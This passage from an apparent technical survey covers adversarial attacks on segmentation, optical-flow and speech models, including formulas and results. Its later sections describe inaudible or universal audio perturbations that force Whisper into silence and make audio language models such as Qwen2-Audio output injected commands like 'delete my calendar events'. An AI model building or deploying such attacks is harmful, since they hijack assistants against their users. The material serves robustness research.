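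They describe detectors as generally harder to attack, but the VGG-based detector took fewer steps on average than the VGG-based segmentation network (41 versus 54). The method's reliance on a proposal stage is a bigger practical problem, because not every detector has one. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a benchmark that includes 61 detectors, uses PGD and a closely related attack because specialised attacks would need adapting to each architecture.

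DAG perturbations transferred mainly between networks with the same architecture. Those made on the VGG-based segmentation network cut the score of a network with the same architecture but more training data from 67.09% to 16.36%, while the score of a DeepLab network built on a 101-layer ResNet fell only from 76.11% to 73.98%. Architecture seemed to matter more than the task. On another set of images, perturbations from the VGG-based detector lowered the VGG-based segmentation network's score from 54.87% to 43.06%, while those from a segmentation network built on AlexNet lowered it only to 54.08%.

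### Why average cross-entropy stalls

The obvious alternative to DAG is to run PGD on the average cross-entropy over all pixels, but this loss gives more weight to pixels that are already misclassified, which can send a whole step in the wrong direction. For example, suppose there are four pixels and two classes, and the network gives the correct class a probability of 2% at pixel A, 10% at B, 60% at C and 90% at D, so A and B are already misclassified.

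With two classes, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the log-odds of the correct class has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of that class. This size is 0.98 at A, 0.90 at B, 0.40 at C and 0.10 at D. Suppose that raising one input value lowers the log-odds at A and B by 1 and raises them at C and D by 1. Then A and B together contribute +1.88 to the gradient of the total loss with respect to that input value, and C and D contribute −0.50. PGD follows the sign of the sum, which is positive, so it raises the value.

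| | A | B | C | D | Total loss | Wrong pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2% | 10% | 60% | 90% | 6.83 | 2 |
| Raise the input value (PGD's step) | 0.7% | 3.9% | 80% | 96% | 8.40 | 2 |
| Lower it | 5.3% | 23% | 36% | 77% | 5.70 | 3 |

PGD increases the average loss but fools no new pixels, and it makes pixels C and D harder to fool. The other step fools C, but an attacker who maximises the average loss would reject it because it lowers that loss.

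A real image has many input values, and changing some of them helps the attack at every pixel, so PGD slows down instead of stopping. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, tracked the loss during attacks and found that misclassified pixels soon accounted for most of it. Early tests with such slow attacks led some researchers to think segmentation networks were inherently more robust than classifiers, a belief that Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, call mistaken.

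### Reweighting the pixels

SegPGD splits the loss into two sums, one over the set $P^T$ of correctly classified pixels and one over the set $P^F$ of misclassified ones. With $N$ pixels and a cross-entropy of $L_i$ at pixel $i$, the attacker maximises

$$\frac{1-\lambda}{N}\sum_{i\in P^T}L_i+\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i\in P^F}L_i,\qquad \lambda(t)=\frac{t-1}{2T},$$

where $t$ is the current step and $T$ the total. At the first step $\lambda$ is 0 and only correct pixels count. By the end it is close to one half, which is ordinary cross-entropy again. Gu and colleagues bring the misclassified pixels back because pixels that the attack ignores can recover. They regard DAG as roughly the special case in which $\lambda$ stays at 0, and found it weaker than SegPGD for the same amount of computation.

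Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, replaced the split between right and wrong with a sliding scale. They multiply each pixel's loss by the cosine similarity between the network's predicted probabilities $\mathbf{p}_i$ and the correct answer $\mathbf{y}_i$, a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere:

$$\sum_i \cos(\mathbf{p}_i,\mathbf{y}_i)\,L_i.$$

The cosine is near 1 for a confident correct prediction and near 0 for a confident wrong one. The attacker has to treat it as a fixed weight when computing gradients. The product shrinks as a pixel becomes more wrong, so differentiating through the cosine while maximising the product would push badly misclassified pixels back towards the right label.

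TsallisPGD changes the loss itself. For the correct class's probability $p$ and a parameter $q\neq 1$, the loss at one pixel and its derivative are

$$\mathcal{L}_q(p)=\frac{1-p^{1-q}}{1-q},\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_q}{\partial p}=p^{1-q}\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}}{\partial p},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is ordinary cross-entropy, the limit as $q$ approaches 1. When $q$ is below 1, the factor $p^{1-q}$ shrinks the gradient of pixels that are already lost. In the two-class case the gradient with respect to the log-odds is proportional to $p^{1-q}(1-p)$, which peaks at $p=(1-q)/(2-q)$. Matyasko and colleagues start at $q=-2$, where the peak is at 75%, and raise $q$ steadily to 1, so the attack begins with confident correct pixels and ends as plain cross-entropy.

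For the four pixels above, the methods divide the gradient as follows (rounded).

| Method | A (2%) | B (10%) | C (60%) | D (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 41% | 38% | 17% | 4% |
| DAG | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| SegPGD, first step | 0% | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| CosPGD | 4% | 18% | 60% | 18% |
| TsallisPGD, first step | 0% | 1% | 54% | 46% |

Every method except cross-entropy would take the step that fools C. Houdini's bell-curve weights are also larger for pixels near the boundary, though its segmentation results were mixed.

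### How much the weights help

Gu and colleagues tested SegPGD on PSPNet and DeepLabv3, using VOC and the Cityscapes street scenes with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. At that budget, SegPGD has little room to improve on PGD against ordinary networks, since 100 steps of PGD already cut PSPNet's mIoU on VOC from 76.64% to 3.37%. The comparison is more informative on robust networks, which are trained on adversarial examples. After 100 steps, one such PSPNet had an mIoU of 13.89% under PGD and 9.67% under SegPGD. For a version trained with a stronger attack, the scores were closer, at 16.97% under PGD and 16.20% under SegPGD.

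Matyasko and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with seven pairs of model and dataset at three $L_\infty$ budgets each. The models included PSPNet, UPerNet and the transformer-based Segmenter, and the datasets included VOC, Cityscapes and ADE20K, which contains varied scenes. Every attack ran for 300 steps and used the same automatic rule for step sizes. They included two losses from Croce, Singh and Hein: the Jensen-Shannon divergence, whose gradient stays bounded on misclassified pixels, and masked cross-entropy, which counts only pixels that are still classified correctly. The table gives mIoU after attack, in percent, for some of the settings. Lower values mean a stronger attack.

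| Model, dataset and budget | Before attack | Cross-entropy | SegPGD | CosPGD | Jensen-Shannon | Masked | TsallisPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, Cityscapes, 0.25/255 | 68.6 | 12.9 | 9.2 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Robust PSPNet, VOC, 0.5/255 | 76.9 | 18.0 | 12.5 | 11.6 | 12.9 | 10.6 | 10.3 |
| Robust UPerNet, VOC, 4/255 | 75.2 | 65.5 | 64.7 | 65.0 | 64.8 | 65.8 | 64.7 |
| Robust UPerNet, VOC, 12/255 | 75.2 | 23.2 | 11.6 | 12.6 | 15.2 | 10.1 | 9.7 |
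| Robust Segmenter, ADE20K, 12/255 | 28.6 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Average rank, all 21 settings | | 5.86 | 3.52 | 2.57 | 3.86 | 2.76 | 1.57 |

TsallisPGD has the best average rank, and its mIoU is the lowest or tied for lowest in 13 of the 21 settings. But its largest lead over the best competing attack is only 0.4 percentage points of mIoU, and each attack had a single random start. Replacing plain cross-entropy matters a lot, much more than which loss replaces it.

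The masked loss is hard to reconcile with Gu and colleagues' argument, because it drops misclassified pixels entirely, much as DAG does, but beat SegPGD on average. It did worst where the budget was small for the model, as at 4/255 on the robust UPerNet, where it was weaker than plain cross-entropy. Pixels that have only just flipped are probably the most likely to return to the correct class, so ignoring them may weaken the attack when the budget is too small to push them further, but not when there is budget to spare.

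### Overrated robustness

A model's measured robustness is only an upper limit on its true robustness, because a better attack might lower the score further. Gu and colleagues tested a PSPNet trained with DDCAT, an early robust training method for segmentation, on VOC. Its mIoU was 28.46% after 10 steps of PGD but only 10.51% after 100. Matyasko and colleagues attacked what appears to be the same model with one eighth of the perturbation budget, and still reduced its mIoU to 8.3% using a plain cross-entropy loss. They ran 300 steps and adjusted the step size during the attack, whereas Gu and colleagues kept it fixed. Scores from different papers are therefore not comparable, even for the same network.

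Croce, Singh and Hein responded with SEA, an evaluation that runs several attacks with different losses and keeps the most damaging result for each image. This exposes weaknesses that any one loss misses. Matyasko and colleagues used SEA to combine versions of their own attack with different fixed values of $q$. At 12/255, cross-entropy left the robust UPerNet with 52.4% of VOC pixels correct, the best single value of $q$ left 31.5%, and the combination left 27.2%. Testing with cross-entropy alone would therefore have given nearly twice the accuracy that the combination left. The moving schedule of TsallisPGD reached 30.7% in one run, which is most of the benefit, but the ensemble is still stronger.

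Minimum-perturbation attacks fix the damage, for example 99% of pixels wrong, and search for the smallest change that causes it, following Szegedy and colleagues' original definition of adversarial examples. This avoids relying on a fixed budget, which can be too large or too small to distinguish between models. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* reports that almost all of its segmentation models failed completely at an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, which made them hard to compare.

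The TsallisPGD results give a rough idea of what measuring the smallest effective perturbation would show. By linear interpolation between the tested budgets, pixel accuracy on VOC falls to 50% at about 0.36/255 for the robust PSPNet and about 10/255 for the robust UPerNet. The UPerNet therefore withstands a perturbation nearly 30 times as large, although both models would look weak if tested only at 12/255 or above. A minimum-perturbation attack would find this threshold separately for each image.

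### Context can spread an error or repair it

Segmentation networks compute each pixel's label from a wide area of the image, and PSPNet also pools features over the whole image. The loss at one pixel therefore usually has a nonzero gradient with respect to distant input pixels. An attacker can run PGD with the perturbation confined to one region and the loss summed over another, which may change an object's labels without altering the object's own pixels. How far the effect reaches depends on how heavily the network relies on distant context.

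The same context can also undo an attack. If the surroundings still look like road, the network may label an altered patch as road too. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, call this perturbation smoothing. Their attack, EroSeg, starts with the pixels that give way most easily, which are often at the edges of objects, and then spreads to more stable ones. At step $t$ it counts only correctly classified pixels whose highest class probability is below a threshold

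$$\tau_t=1-(1-\tau_0)\,e^{-\beta t},$$

with $\tau_0=0.8$ and $\beta=0.8$. The threshold passes 0.91 at the first step and 0.99 by the fourth, so nearly all correct pixels join early on. EroSeg also gives foreground pixels a weight of 0.7 and background pixels 0.3. With a budget of 8/255, it cut the mIoU of ordinary DeepLabv3 and PSPNet networks on VOC to below 3% in ten steps, and beat PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD throughout a range of 3 to 50 steps.

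It is less certain that EroSeg outperforms other attacks because it overcomes smoothing. Its formula selects pixels by confidence and doesn't use information about which pixels are neighbours. The foreground weight also suits mIoU, which counts every class equally, because 20 of the 21 VOC classes are foreground. A direct test would compare the same attack on the same pixels with and without their surroundings.

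EroSeg works in the opposite order to TsallisPGD, which starts with pixels the model is confident about and finishes with uncertain ones. Both attacks beat SegPGD and CosPGD in their own experiments, but neither paper compares the two. The number of steps may explain why both orders work. An attack with ten steps could do better by taking the easy pixels first, while one with 300 has enough steps to start with the hard ones.

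### Optical flow

An optical-flow network takes two consecutive video frames and estimates how far each pixel has moved horizontally and vertically. These estimates are continuous, so no pixel is simply right or wrong. The usual measure is the average end-point error, the mean distance between the predicted and true motion vectors. It is differentiable almost everywhere, and an earlier attack called PCFA minimises it directly, with a target flow in place of the true one.

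SegPGD can't be used on optical flow because it requires each pixel to be classed as correct or incorrect, but CosPGD requires only a measure of how closely the prediction matches the target. For a targeted attack, Agnihotri and colleagues weight each pixel's loss by one minus the cosine similarity between the two, so that pixels far from the target count most. In one example, they attack RAFT, an optical flow network, on frames from the animated film *Sintel*, with a target of no motion at all. With the same perturbation budget and number of steps, PGD reached the target in only parts of the picture, while CosPGD reached it almost everywhere.

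The attack's cosine is an imperfect measure of agreement for optical flow. The attack first passes each flow vector through softmax, the function that turns class scores into probabilities, and softmax depends only on the difference between the vector's two components. The vectors (5, 5) and (0, 0) both become (0.5, 0.5), so the attack would give no weight to a pixel whose predicted flow is about seven pixels from the target. Motion along exactly that diagonal is rare, so the effect may be small in practice.

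### One perturbation for every image

The attacks so far compute a new perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern $\delta$ that the attacker adds to every image, having optimised it on $K$ examples:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell\big(f(x_k+\delta),y_k\big).$$

The pattern has to work on images that were not among the $K$. This is harder, but the attacker can do all the computation in advance. Metzen and colleagues applied the idea to segmentation in 2017, and one of their aims was to remove pedestrians from the label maps of road scenes. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), their patterns worked with high probability on validation images that had not been used to make the patterns.

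*Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, September 2026) applied the idea to SAM3, one of Meta's Segment Anything models. SAM3 has no fixed list of classes. A user types a noun phrase, clicks on a point or draws a box, and the model outlines the matching objects. Before SAM3 outlines anything, its detector estimates whether the object is present, both in the frame as a whole and at particular places.

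AdvPCS attacks those presence scores. Its main terms are squared distances between the scores and a target of about −4.6, which corresponds to a probability of 1%. If the detector finds nothing, the model has nothing to outline, so the attacker doesn't have to flip pixels one by one. To make the pattern work for any prompt, Zhou and colleagues optimise it against the most difficult prompts. They generate similar phrases, shift the points and enlarge the boxes, then keep the versions with the highest presence scores. For video, another term disrupts the memory that SAM3 carries from frame to frame.

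They made the patterns with a budget of 10/255 on frames from SA-CO, a dataset with text labels. On single SA-CO images with text prompts, mIoU fell from 78.42% to 3.96%, averaged over SAM3, its update SAM3.1 and a smaller model, EfficientSAM3. The next table compares this result with those for box prompts on DAVIS, a video dataset not used to make the patterns.

| Model | Text, SA-CO images | Box, DAVIS images | Box, DAVIS video |
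|---|---|---|---|
| SAM3 | 87.54% → 0.07% | 87.98% → 3.95% | 88.14% → 41.13% |
| SAM3.1 | 72.65% → 0.61% | 88.49% → 14.91% | 88.90% → 61.14% |
| EfficientSAM3 | 75.06% → 11.19% | 65.95% → 52.89% | 53.88% → 23.77% |
| Average | 78.42% → 3.96% | 80.81% → 23.92% | 76.97% → 42.01% |

The headline figure therefore comes from the most favourable conditions: text prompts, still images, and the dataset that supplied the training frames. The dataset alone doesn't explain the difference, because SAM3 fell from 68.21% to 0.32% on DAVIS images when prompted with a single point. Information about where the object is helps the model most. Under attack, SAM3's average score on three video datasets was 7.45% with one point per object and 19.71% with five.

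Patterns made on one model also lowered the scores of the others. AdvPCS was clearly stronger overall than UAP-SAM2, an earlier universal attack. On images, it lowered SAM3's average score to 2.49%, compared with 11.58% for UAP-SAM2. On SA-CO videos with text prompts, though, UAP-SAM2 had already lowered SAM3's score to 1.18%. Zhou and colleagues warn that AdvPCS may not work on conventional segmentation networks or the first two Segment Anything models, because it targets the prediction of whether a concept is present.

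## Attacks on speech recognition

Unlike the labels in a segmentation map, the letters of a transcript have no fixed places in the recording. People speak at different speeds, and nothing in the sound marks where one letter stops and the next begins. An attacker who wants a particular sentence therefore has to control both which letters the recogniser outputs and when it outputs them. Houdini only pushed transcripts towards similar-sounding phrases, and forcing an arbitrary sentence required a different attack.

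### How a recogniser turns frames into text

DeepSpeech, the recogniser that Carlini and Wagner attacked, cuts a recording into 50 frames per second. For each frame, a recurrent network outputs a probability for each of 28 symbols: the 26 letters, the space, and a "blank" that stands for no new letter. An alignment consists of one symbol per frame. To read it as text, the recogniser merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks, so "hheel–lo" becomes "hello". (The dash is a blank, which keeps the two l's apart.)

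Many alignments give the same text, and connectionist temporal classification, or CTC, adds up their probabilities. If $y^i_s$ is the probability of symbol $s$ at frame $i$, and $\Pi(p)$ is the set of alignments that read as the phrase $p$, then

$$\Pr(p\mid x)=\sum_{\pi\in\Pi(p)}\ \prod_i y^i_{\pi_i}.$$

The CTC loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. Suppose a recording has three frames and the only symbols are "n", "o" and the blank.

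| Symbol | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| o | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| blank | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Five alignments read as "no": nno (0.6 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.108), noo (0.108), no– (0.054), n–o (0.144) and –no (0.054). Their probabilities add up to 0.468, which gives a CTC loss of 0.76. The word "on" also has five alignments, but their probabilities add up to only 0.028, which gives a loss of 3.6.

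Real recordings have too many alignments to list. In a one-second clip, a ten-letter word without double letters has about $4\times10^{15}$ alignments, and the recogniser sums their probabilities by dynamic programming. A greedy decoder approximates the most probable text by taking the most probable symbol in each frame, here n–o, which gives "no". A beam-search decoder follows several candidates at once and takes more of their alignments into account.

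To make the greedy decoder make a mistake, an attacker only has to raise the blank above "o" in frame 3, because n–– reads as "n". To get "on", the attacker has to change at least frames 1 and 3, giving o–n, and the other four alignments of "on" require changes in all three frames. A five-second clip has 250 frames, whose top symbols must jointly spell the target, whereas an attack on a classifier has to get only one label right. If an attack got each frame right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all 250 right only 8% of the time. Many alignments spell the target, though, and the attacker can use whichever is easiest, which makes up for some of this difficulty.

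### Forcing a chosen sentence

Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack changes the waveform $x$ itself. They measure a perturbation $\delta$ by comparing its loudest sample with the loudest sample of the recording, in decibels:

$$\mathrm{dB}_x(\delta)=20\log_{10}\frac{\max_i|\delta_i|}{\max_i|x_i|}.$$

At −20 dB the perturbation peaks at a tenth of the recording's peak, and at −40 dB at a hundredth. For a target sentence $t$, the attacker solves

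$$\min_\delta\ \|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot\text{CTC-loss}(x+\delta,t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{dB}_x(\delta)\le\tau,$$

where $c$ sets the importance of the transcript relative to the quietness of the perturbation.

The attack starts with a loose limit $\tau$ on the perturbation's peak and follows the gradient through the whole recogniser, including the step that converts sound into frequency features. Once the transcript matches the target, the attacker lowers $\tau$ and continues from the current perturbation, repeating this until the search finds no solution within the limit. Carlini and Wagner lower the limit in steps because minimising the peak directly often makes the optimiser oscillate around a solution.

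Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice dataset and randomly chose ten incorrect sentences as targets for each. Every attack produced the exact target sentence. The mean distortion was −31 dB relative to the recording, or about 3% of its peak, and the 95% interval ran from −15 dB (18%) to −45 dB (0.6%). A gap of 31 dB is roughly the difference in loudness between a person talking and the background noise of a quiet room. Generating each example took about an hour on a single graphics card.

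The CTC loss wastes effort much as cross-entropy does in segmentation. If the target is "ABCD" and the recogniser already outputs "ABCX", lowering the loss still makes the "A" more like an "A", although only the "X" has to change. Carlini and Wagner therefore add a second stage. They fix the alignment $\pi$ that the first stage found, and penalise a frame only by the amount by which a wrong symbol beats the right one:

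$$\ell_i=\max\Big(\max_{s\neq\pi_i} f(x+\delta)^i_s-f(x+\delta)^i_{\pi_i},\ 0\Big).$$

(The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which contradicts its own description.) In the three-frame example, if the fixed alignment were o–n, frame 2 would add nothing to the loss because the blank already scores highest there. Each frame also has its own weight in place of the single $c$, so one difficult letter doesn't force the attacker to raise the weight on every frame.

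This refinement lowered the mean distortion to −38 dB, a little over 1% of the peak. But it guarantees success only against a greedy decoder. A beam-search decoder often output a transcription that was closer to the target than to the original but didn't match the target exactly.

A perturbation below −45 dB was enough to make DeepSpeech transcribe nothing, while making it transcribe classical music as a chosen sentence took a louder one, at about −20 dB. FGSM could cause errors but could not produce a chosen sentence, because moving the input in a single direction soon stopped reducing the loss. The near-linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues used to explain adversarial images is therefore not enough to explain these audio examples.

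### Hiding noise under louder sound

The peak of a perturbation doesn't reliably show whether people can hear it. A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, which is called frequency masking. MP3 encoders use this effect to decide which parts of a sound to drop. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2018) used the same kind of hearing thresholds to shape perturbations against a recogniser that combined a neural network with a hidden Markov model, an older statistical method. Listening tests showed a large improvement in sound quality.

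Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, turned masking into a loss term. They split the recording into overlapping windows of 128 milliseconds and find the audible peaks in each window's spectrum. Each peak raises the hearing threshold around it. If $\theta_x(k)$ is the combined threshold at frequency $k$, and $\bar p_\delta(k)$ is the perturbation's level on the same scale, the penalty is the average over all frequencies of

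$$\max\{\bar p_\delta(k)-\theta_x(k),\ 0\}.$$

For example, a 38 dB perturbation receives no penalty at a frequency where the threshold is 40 dB, but a 26 dB perturbation receives a penalty of 6 where the threshold is 20 dB.

Qin and colleagues found the masking penalty hard to minimise from the start, so they first ran an attack like Carlini and Wagner's, with a shrinking limit on the perturbation's peak. They then removed the limit and added the penalty, raising its weight while the example worked and lowering it when the example failed.

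Qin et al. (2019) attacked Lingvo, an encoder-decoder recogniser that does not use CTC, with noise masked by louder sounds in the recording. All 1,000 adversarial examples produced their target sentences exactly, whereas Lingvo transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered recordings without a mistake. In an online study with 80 participants, listeners reported background noise in 19% of the original clips, 23% of the masked examples, and 66% of examples made with Carlini and Wagner's method. The masked noise was not completely inaudible, since listeners who compared a masked example with the original chose the original as more natural 66% of the time.

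### Playing the sound through the air

Carlini and Wagner's examples worked as digital files but failed when a loudspeaker played them to a microphone. In a room, the microphone picks up the direct sound along with many echoes, which are weaker, delayed copies of it. The room's impulse response $r$ describes these copies, and convolving the sound $x$ with $r$ to get $x*r$ adds them up.

The usual remedy is expectation over transformation, which minimises the average loss over many random distortions:

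$$\min_\delta\ \mathbb{E}_r\big[\ell\big(f((x+\delta)*r),t\big)\big].$$

The attacker simulates a new room at each step, so the perturbation cannot depend on one pattern of echoes. Qin and colleagues made examples with 1,000 simulated rooms and tested them in 100 others. No example worked without this hardening, but 63% to 65% produced the target sentence with it, or 50% once masking was added. These rates are high given that Lingvo transcribed only 31% of the unaltered recordings perfectly in the same rooms. But listeners noticed noise in 83% of the hardened examples even with masking, compared with 6% of the originals.

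Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, made adversarial examples to be played aloud. They asked 25 people to listen to each of six successful examples and pick the hidden phrase from a list of eight. For five of the six, only one or two people picked correctly, which is no better than guessing. However, Qin and colleagues point out that the phrases had only two or three words, and that one perturbation was larger than the original sound.

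*Imperio* (2019) attacked a recogniser with a hidden Markov model. The attack worked in different rooms, at distances of several metres, and even when the microphone recorded only reflections. Examples made with simulated rooms were more robust than those made with measured rooms, so an attacker does not need to know the room beforehand. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi, 2023) combined masking and echoes in a single optimisation.

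Someone attacking live speech also has to act before the speaker has finished. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) built a system that processes the first few seconds of speech, predicts the next words with a language model, and generates a three-second perturbation to play over them. They limited the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the ratio of the speech's energy to the perturbation's, to 20 dB, at which the perturbation has a tenth of the speech's amplitude. In the attack's best case, the word error rate of Wav2Vec 2.0, a CTC recogniser, rose from 2% to 36%, about three times the rate under an earlier live attack.

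The attack beat even PGD, which had access to the whole recording, whenever there was no delay between listening and attacking. But PGD could have found the same perturbations, so the PGD baseline was probably far from optimal. A real attacker would also face a delay, because generating a perturbation took about 0.6 seconds.

### Whisper and the end of the transcript

OpenAI's Whisper has an encoder that turns audio into vectors and a decoder that generates the transcript one token at a time until it outputs an end-of-text token. Because Whisper does not use frame-by-frame alignments, an attacker can use ordinary cross-entropy on the tokens of the target sentence as the loss.

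Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, attacked every size of Whisper. The table gives word error rates for some of the multilingual models and for a SpeechBrain model trained on much less data. At an SNR of 0 dB the noise is as strong as the speech, and at 40 dB it has a hundredth of the speech's amplitude. The last column gives the success rate of a separate targeted attack.

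| Model | No noise | White noise, 0 dB | PGD, 40 dB | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain | 2.4% | 89.1% | 63.2% | 100% |
| Whisper tiny | 5.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 82.3% |
| Whisper small | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 52.9% |
| Whisper large | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 82.4% |

Whisper small made far fewer errors than SpeechBrain under white noise but about as many under PGD attacks. Whisper's huge training set therefore seems to have helped against random noise but not adversarial noise. For Whisper large, an adversarial perturbation did as much damage as white noise with 100 times the amplitude.

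The targeted attack tried to make the models write "OK Google, browse to evil.com". The first token was the hardest to force, so Olivier and Raj doubled its weight in the loss. The difficulty makes sense because every later token has the start of the target sentence as context. The success rates are rough, since the test used only 17 recordings. Olivier and Raj also say they counted an attack as successful only if its SNR was above 30 dB, but they cannot have applied this rule to every attack, because they report an average of 26.6 dB for successful attacks on Whisper large.

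A transcript can also depend on a single decision early in the process. If the user doesn't specify a language, multilingual Whisper models first identify it, which is ordinary classification. Olivier and Raj fooled this step in Whisper medium with 30 steps of PGD at 45 dB, and the word error rate for Armenian and Lithuanian rose above 100%. (Inserted words can push it past that figure.)

The end-of-text token allows a similar shortcut. Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, trained a 0.64-second sound that makes Whisper output this token first and so transcribe nothing. The attacker puts the sound before the speech and leaves the speech itself unchanged. Raina and colleagues optimise a single universal segment $a$ over $J$ training recordings:

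$$\max_{\|a\|_\infty\le 0.02}\ \prod_{j=1}^{J}\Pr(\text{end of text}\mid a\oplus x_j),$$

where $\oplus$ joins two sounds end to end. To silence DeepSpeech, an attacker has to control every frame, but to silence Whisper they only have to control the first token.

Raina and colleagues trained a segment for each of eight Whisper models, from tiny to medium. The segments muted between 97.8% and 99.7% of unseen LibriSpeech recordings, and at least 92% on three other English datasets. The recordings that were not muted were mostly long, and their transcripts still lost at least two fifths of their words on average. The segments were less reliable when Whisper had to translate, and the one for Whisper medium muted only 10.5% of French recordings.

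### Language models that take audio

A speech language model passes the output of an audio encoder to a large language model, which can transcribe a recording, answer questions about it or follow spoken instructions. Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025) used the muting attack on Qwen2-Audio and Granite-Speech in *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*. The table gives the share of recordings for which each model output nothing.

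| Segment length | Qwen2-Audio, greedy | Qwen2-Audio, beam search | Granite-Speech, greedy | Granite-Speech, beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 s | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 1.6 s | 95.5% | 95.8% | 74.0% | 17.3% |
| 3.2 s | 100% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 46.0% |
| 6.4 s | 100% | 100% | 100% | 81.1% |

The segment length that worked on Whisper was too short for these larger models, but 3.2 seconds was enough for both with greedy decoding. Beam search partly protected Granite-Speech, probably because an empty output must outscore longer candidates. Ma and colleagues also trained segments meant to mute only speakers of a particular gender or language.

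The opposite attack, described in *Never Stop Speaking* (2026), uses perturbations to make speech models generate audio up to their length limit, which wastes computation. Even with a simple baseline loss, the attack succeeded on 79% of clips against LFM2.5-Audio, a small conversational model.

Other attacks make the model output a chosen command. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, optimised two- and four-second noises to make Qwen2-Audio write phrases such as "Hey Qwen, delete my calendar events". The model wrote the exact phrase in all ten random runs at every setting, including a peak amplitude of 1% of the maximum. The test had no password check or separate wake-word detector, which a real assistant might have. To prepare the noises for playback over loudspeakers, Sadasivan and colleagues randomly shifted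 them in time, added other noise and masked parts of their spectrograms during optimisation. They report that the attacks still worked when played through the air.

Another attack pushed the encoder's output away from its normal value to try to disrupt transcription. At 1% amplitude, it caused a word error rate of 28%, making it only slightly more effective than random noise, which caused 21%. Both rates were measured against the model's own transcripts of clean audio.

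Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, had much more success by giving the encoder a target. They synthesised a spoken command and recorded the encoder's output $h_t$ at each of its $L$ frames. They then trained one perturbation to push the output for any recording in the same direction:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le0.02}\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\big(1-\cos(h_t(x+\delta),h_t(x_{\text{target}}))\big)\Big].$$

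Ziv and colleagues' attack on the audio encoder made Qwen2-Audio transcribe recordings as "Unlock the door" 92.6% of the time and as "Hey Qwen" 72.8% of the time, averaged over three datasets not used in training. Random noise never produced either phrase. The attack needs no gradients from the language model, so it used half as much memory and ran 3.7 times as fast as an attack on the full system. They argue that it threatens any product built on a public encoder, but they tested only Qwen2-Audio. The encoder was also the weak point in *SoundBreak* (2026), where changing only the audio caused models that also take video and text to fail in up to 96% of attempts.

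### Compression, filtering and resampling

Carlini and Wagner found that their basic adversarial examples failed after adding random noise too weak to affect normal transcription. To survive such noise, an example needed a perturbation about 10 dB louder. To survive MP3 compression, it needed one about 15 dB louder, which is more than five times the amplitude. MP3 encoding has no useful gradient, so Carlini and Wagner ran the real encoder and then computed gradients as if it had left the sound unchanged.

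Compression is a natural defence against inaudible perturbations because encoders discard what people are unlikely to hear. Noise hidden by masking is probably especially vulnerable. Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026) report in *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* that the attack of Sadasivan and colleagues failed almost completely after compression with EnCodec, a neural audio codec.

Roh and colleagues instead perturb EnCodec's latent code and decode the result into an ordinary sound file, so a codec tends to preserve the change. During optimisation they also pass the sound through Opus, a codec common in internet calls and voice messages, at random bitrates. They tested three models in scenarios that included a bank's voice agent and an automated job interview. After Opus compression at moderate bitrates, the target text appeared in 85.5% of outputs on average. A waveform attack that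 was also optimised through Opus, at a matched signal-to-noise ratio, never exceeded 26%. The latent attack also succeeded 74% to 90% of the time after MP3 compression, which was not used in the optimisation.

Roh and colleagues overlook Carlini and Wagner's MP3 result when they claim that no earlier attack had survived compression. Their own findings are still compatible with that result, since Carlini and Wagner succeeded by making the perturbation louder. Roh and colleagues also wrongly describe Ziv and colleagues' attack as changing the model's internal values, and so say that it trivially survives compression. The attack changes the waveform, so compression may well weaken it.

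Filtering is also an unreliable defence. The attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) changes a recording's acoustic features and uses a vocoder to turn them back into sound. Adversarial examples made on Whisper small gave Wav2Vec 2.0 a word error rate of 42%, which rose to 48% after a filter removed the high frequencies. The filter itself may have caused some of the extra errors.

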